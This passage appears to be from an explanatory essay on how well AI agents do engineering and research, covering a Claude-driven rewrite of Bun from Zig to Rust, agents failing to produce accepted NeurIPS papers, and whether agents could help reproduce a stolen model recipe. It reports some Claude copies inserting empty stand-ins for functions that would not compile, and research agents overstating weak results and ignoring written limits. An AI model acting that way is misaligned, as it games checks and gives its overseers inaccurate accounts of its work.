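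A recent software project shows how much engineering such models can do under good conditions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model worked at once, and after 11 days the new version passed every test. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

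The copies of Claude could work from the old program, which specified what the new one should do, and from existing tests, which made over a million checks and did not depend on either language. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When some copies put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, he changed the instructions.

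The tests still missed 19 faults, which Sumner's team later fixed. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In another case, a placeholder value cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed an old error that the higher one had hidden, just as Anthropic's engineers had exposed another fault by removing their patch.

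AI companies already use models for their own research. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. The paper adds that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, does not mention this work. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how much the model could do without OpenAI's staff.

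Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to chips. They did all the engineering without human help, but when the original authors reviewed the results as they would a conference paper, they rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

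The agents proposed ideas similar to those of the human authors but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model credits unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

Gorman divides knowledge into information, skills, judgement and wisdom, and these agents seem to have had the information and skills but not enough judgement. Knowing when evidence is good enough for a leading conference is also plausibly an example of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, since the standard belongs to a research community and no rulebook states it fully. But a lack of tacit knowledge cannot explain every failure, because the agents also ignored written instructions, including a limit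 on the paper's length.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that agents had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failure was not limited to one model. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 report that agents beat the human baseline in the competition to train GPT-2 quickly. The agents Zhao and colleagues tested a year earlier recovered less than half of an improvement that people had already made. Reproducing a stolen recipe would be closer to this kind of task, or to the Bun translation, than to open-ended research. The thief would have code to work from and a finished model to compare with, although each full-size attempt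 would be far more expensive than running Bun's tests.

Improving on the stolen recipe would require more of the judgement that the agents lacked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with few chips can make better use of them: copying leading laboratories' innovations, training on their models' outputs, or developing better methods faster than they do. Only the last offers a chance of overtaking the leaders. Present agents would therefore probably help a thief more with catching up than with taking the lead, particularly since the original developer has the same model and usually more chips to run it on.
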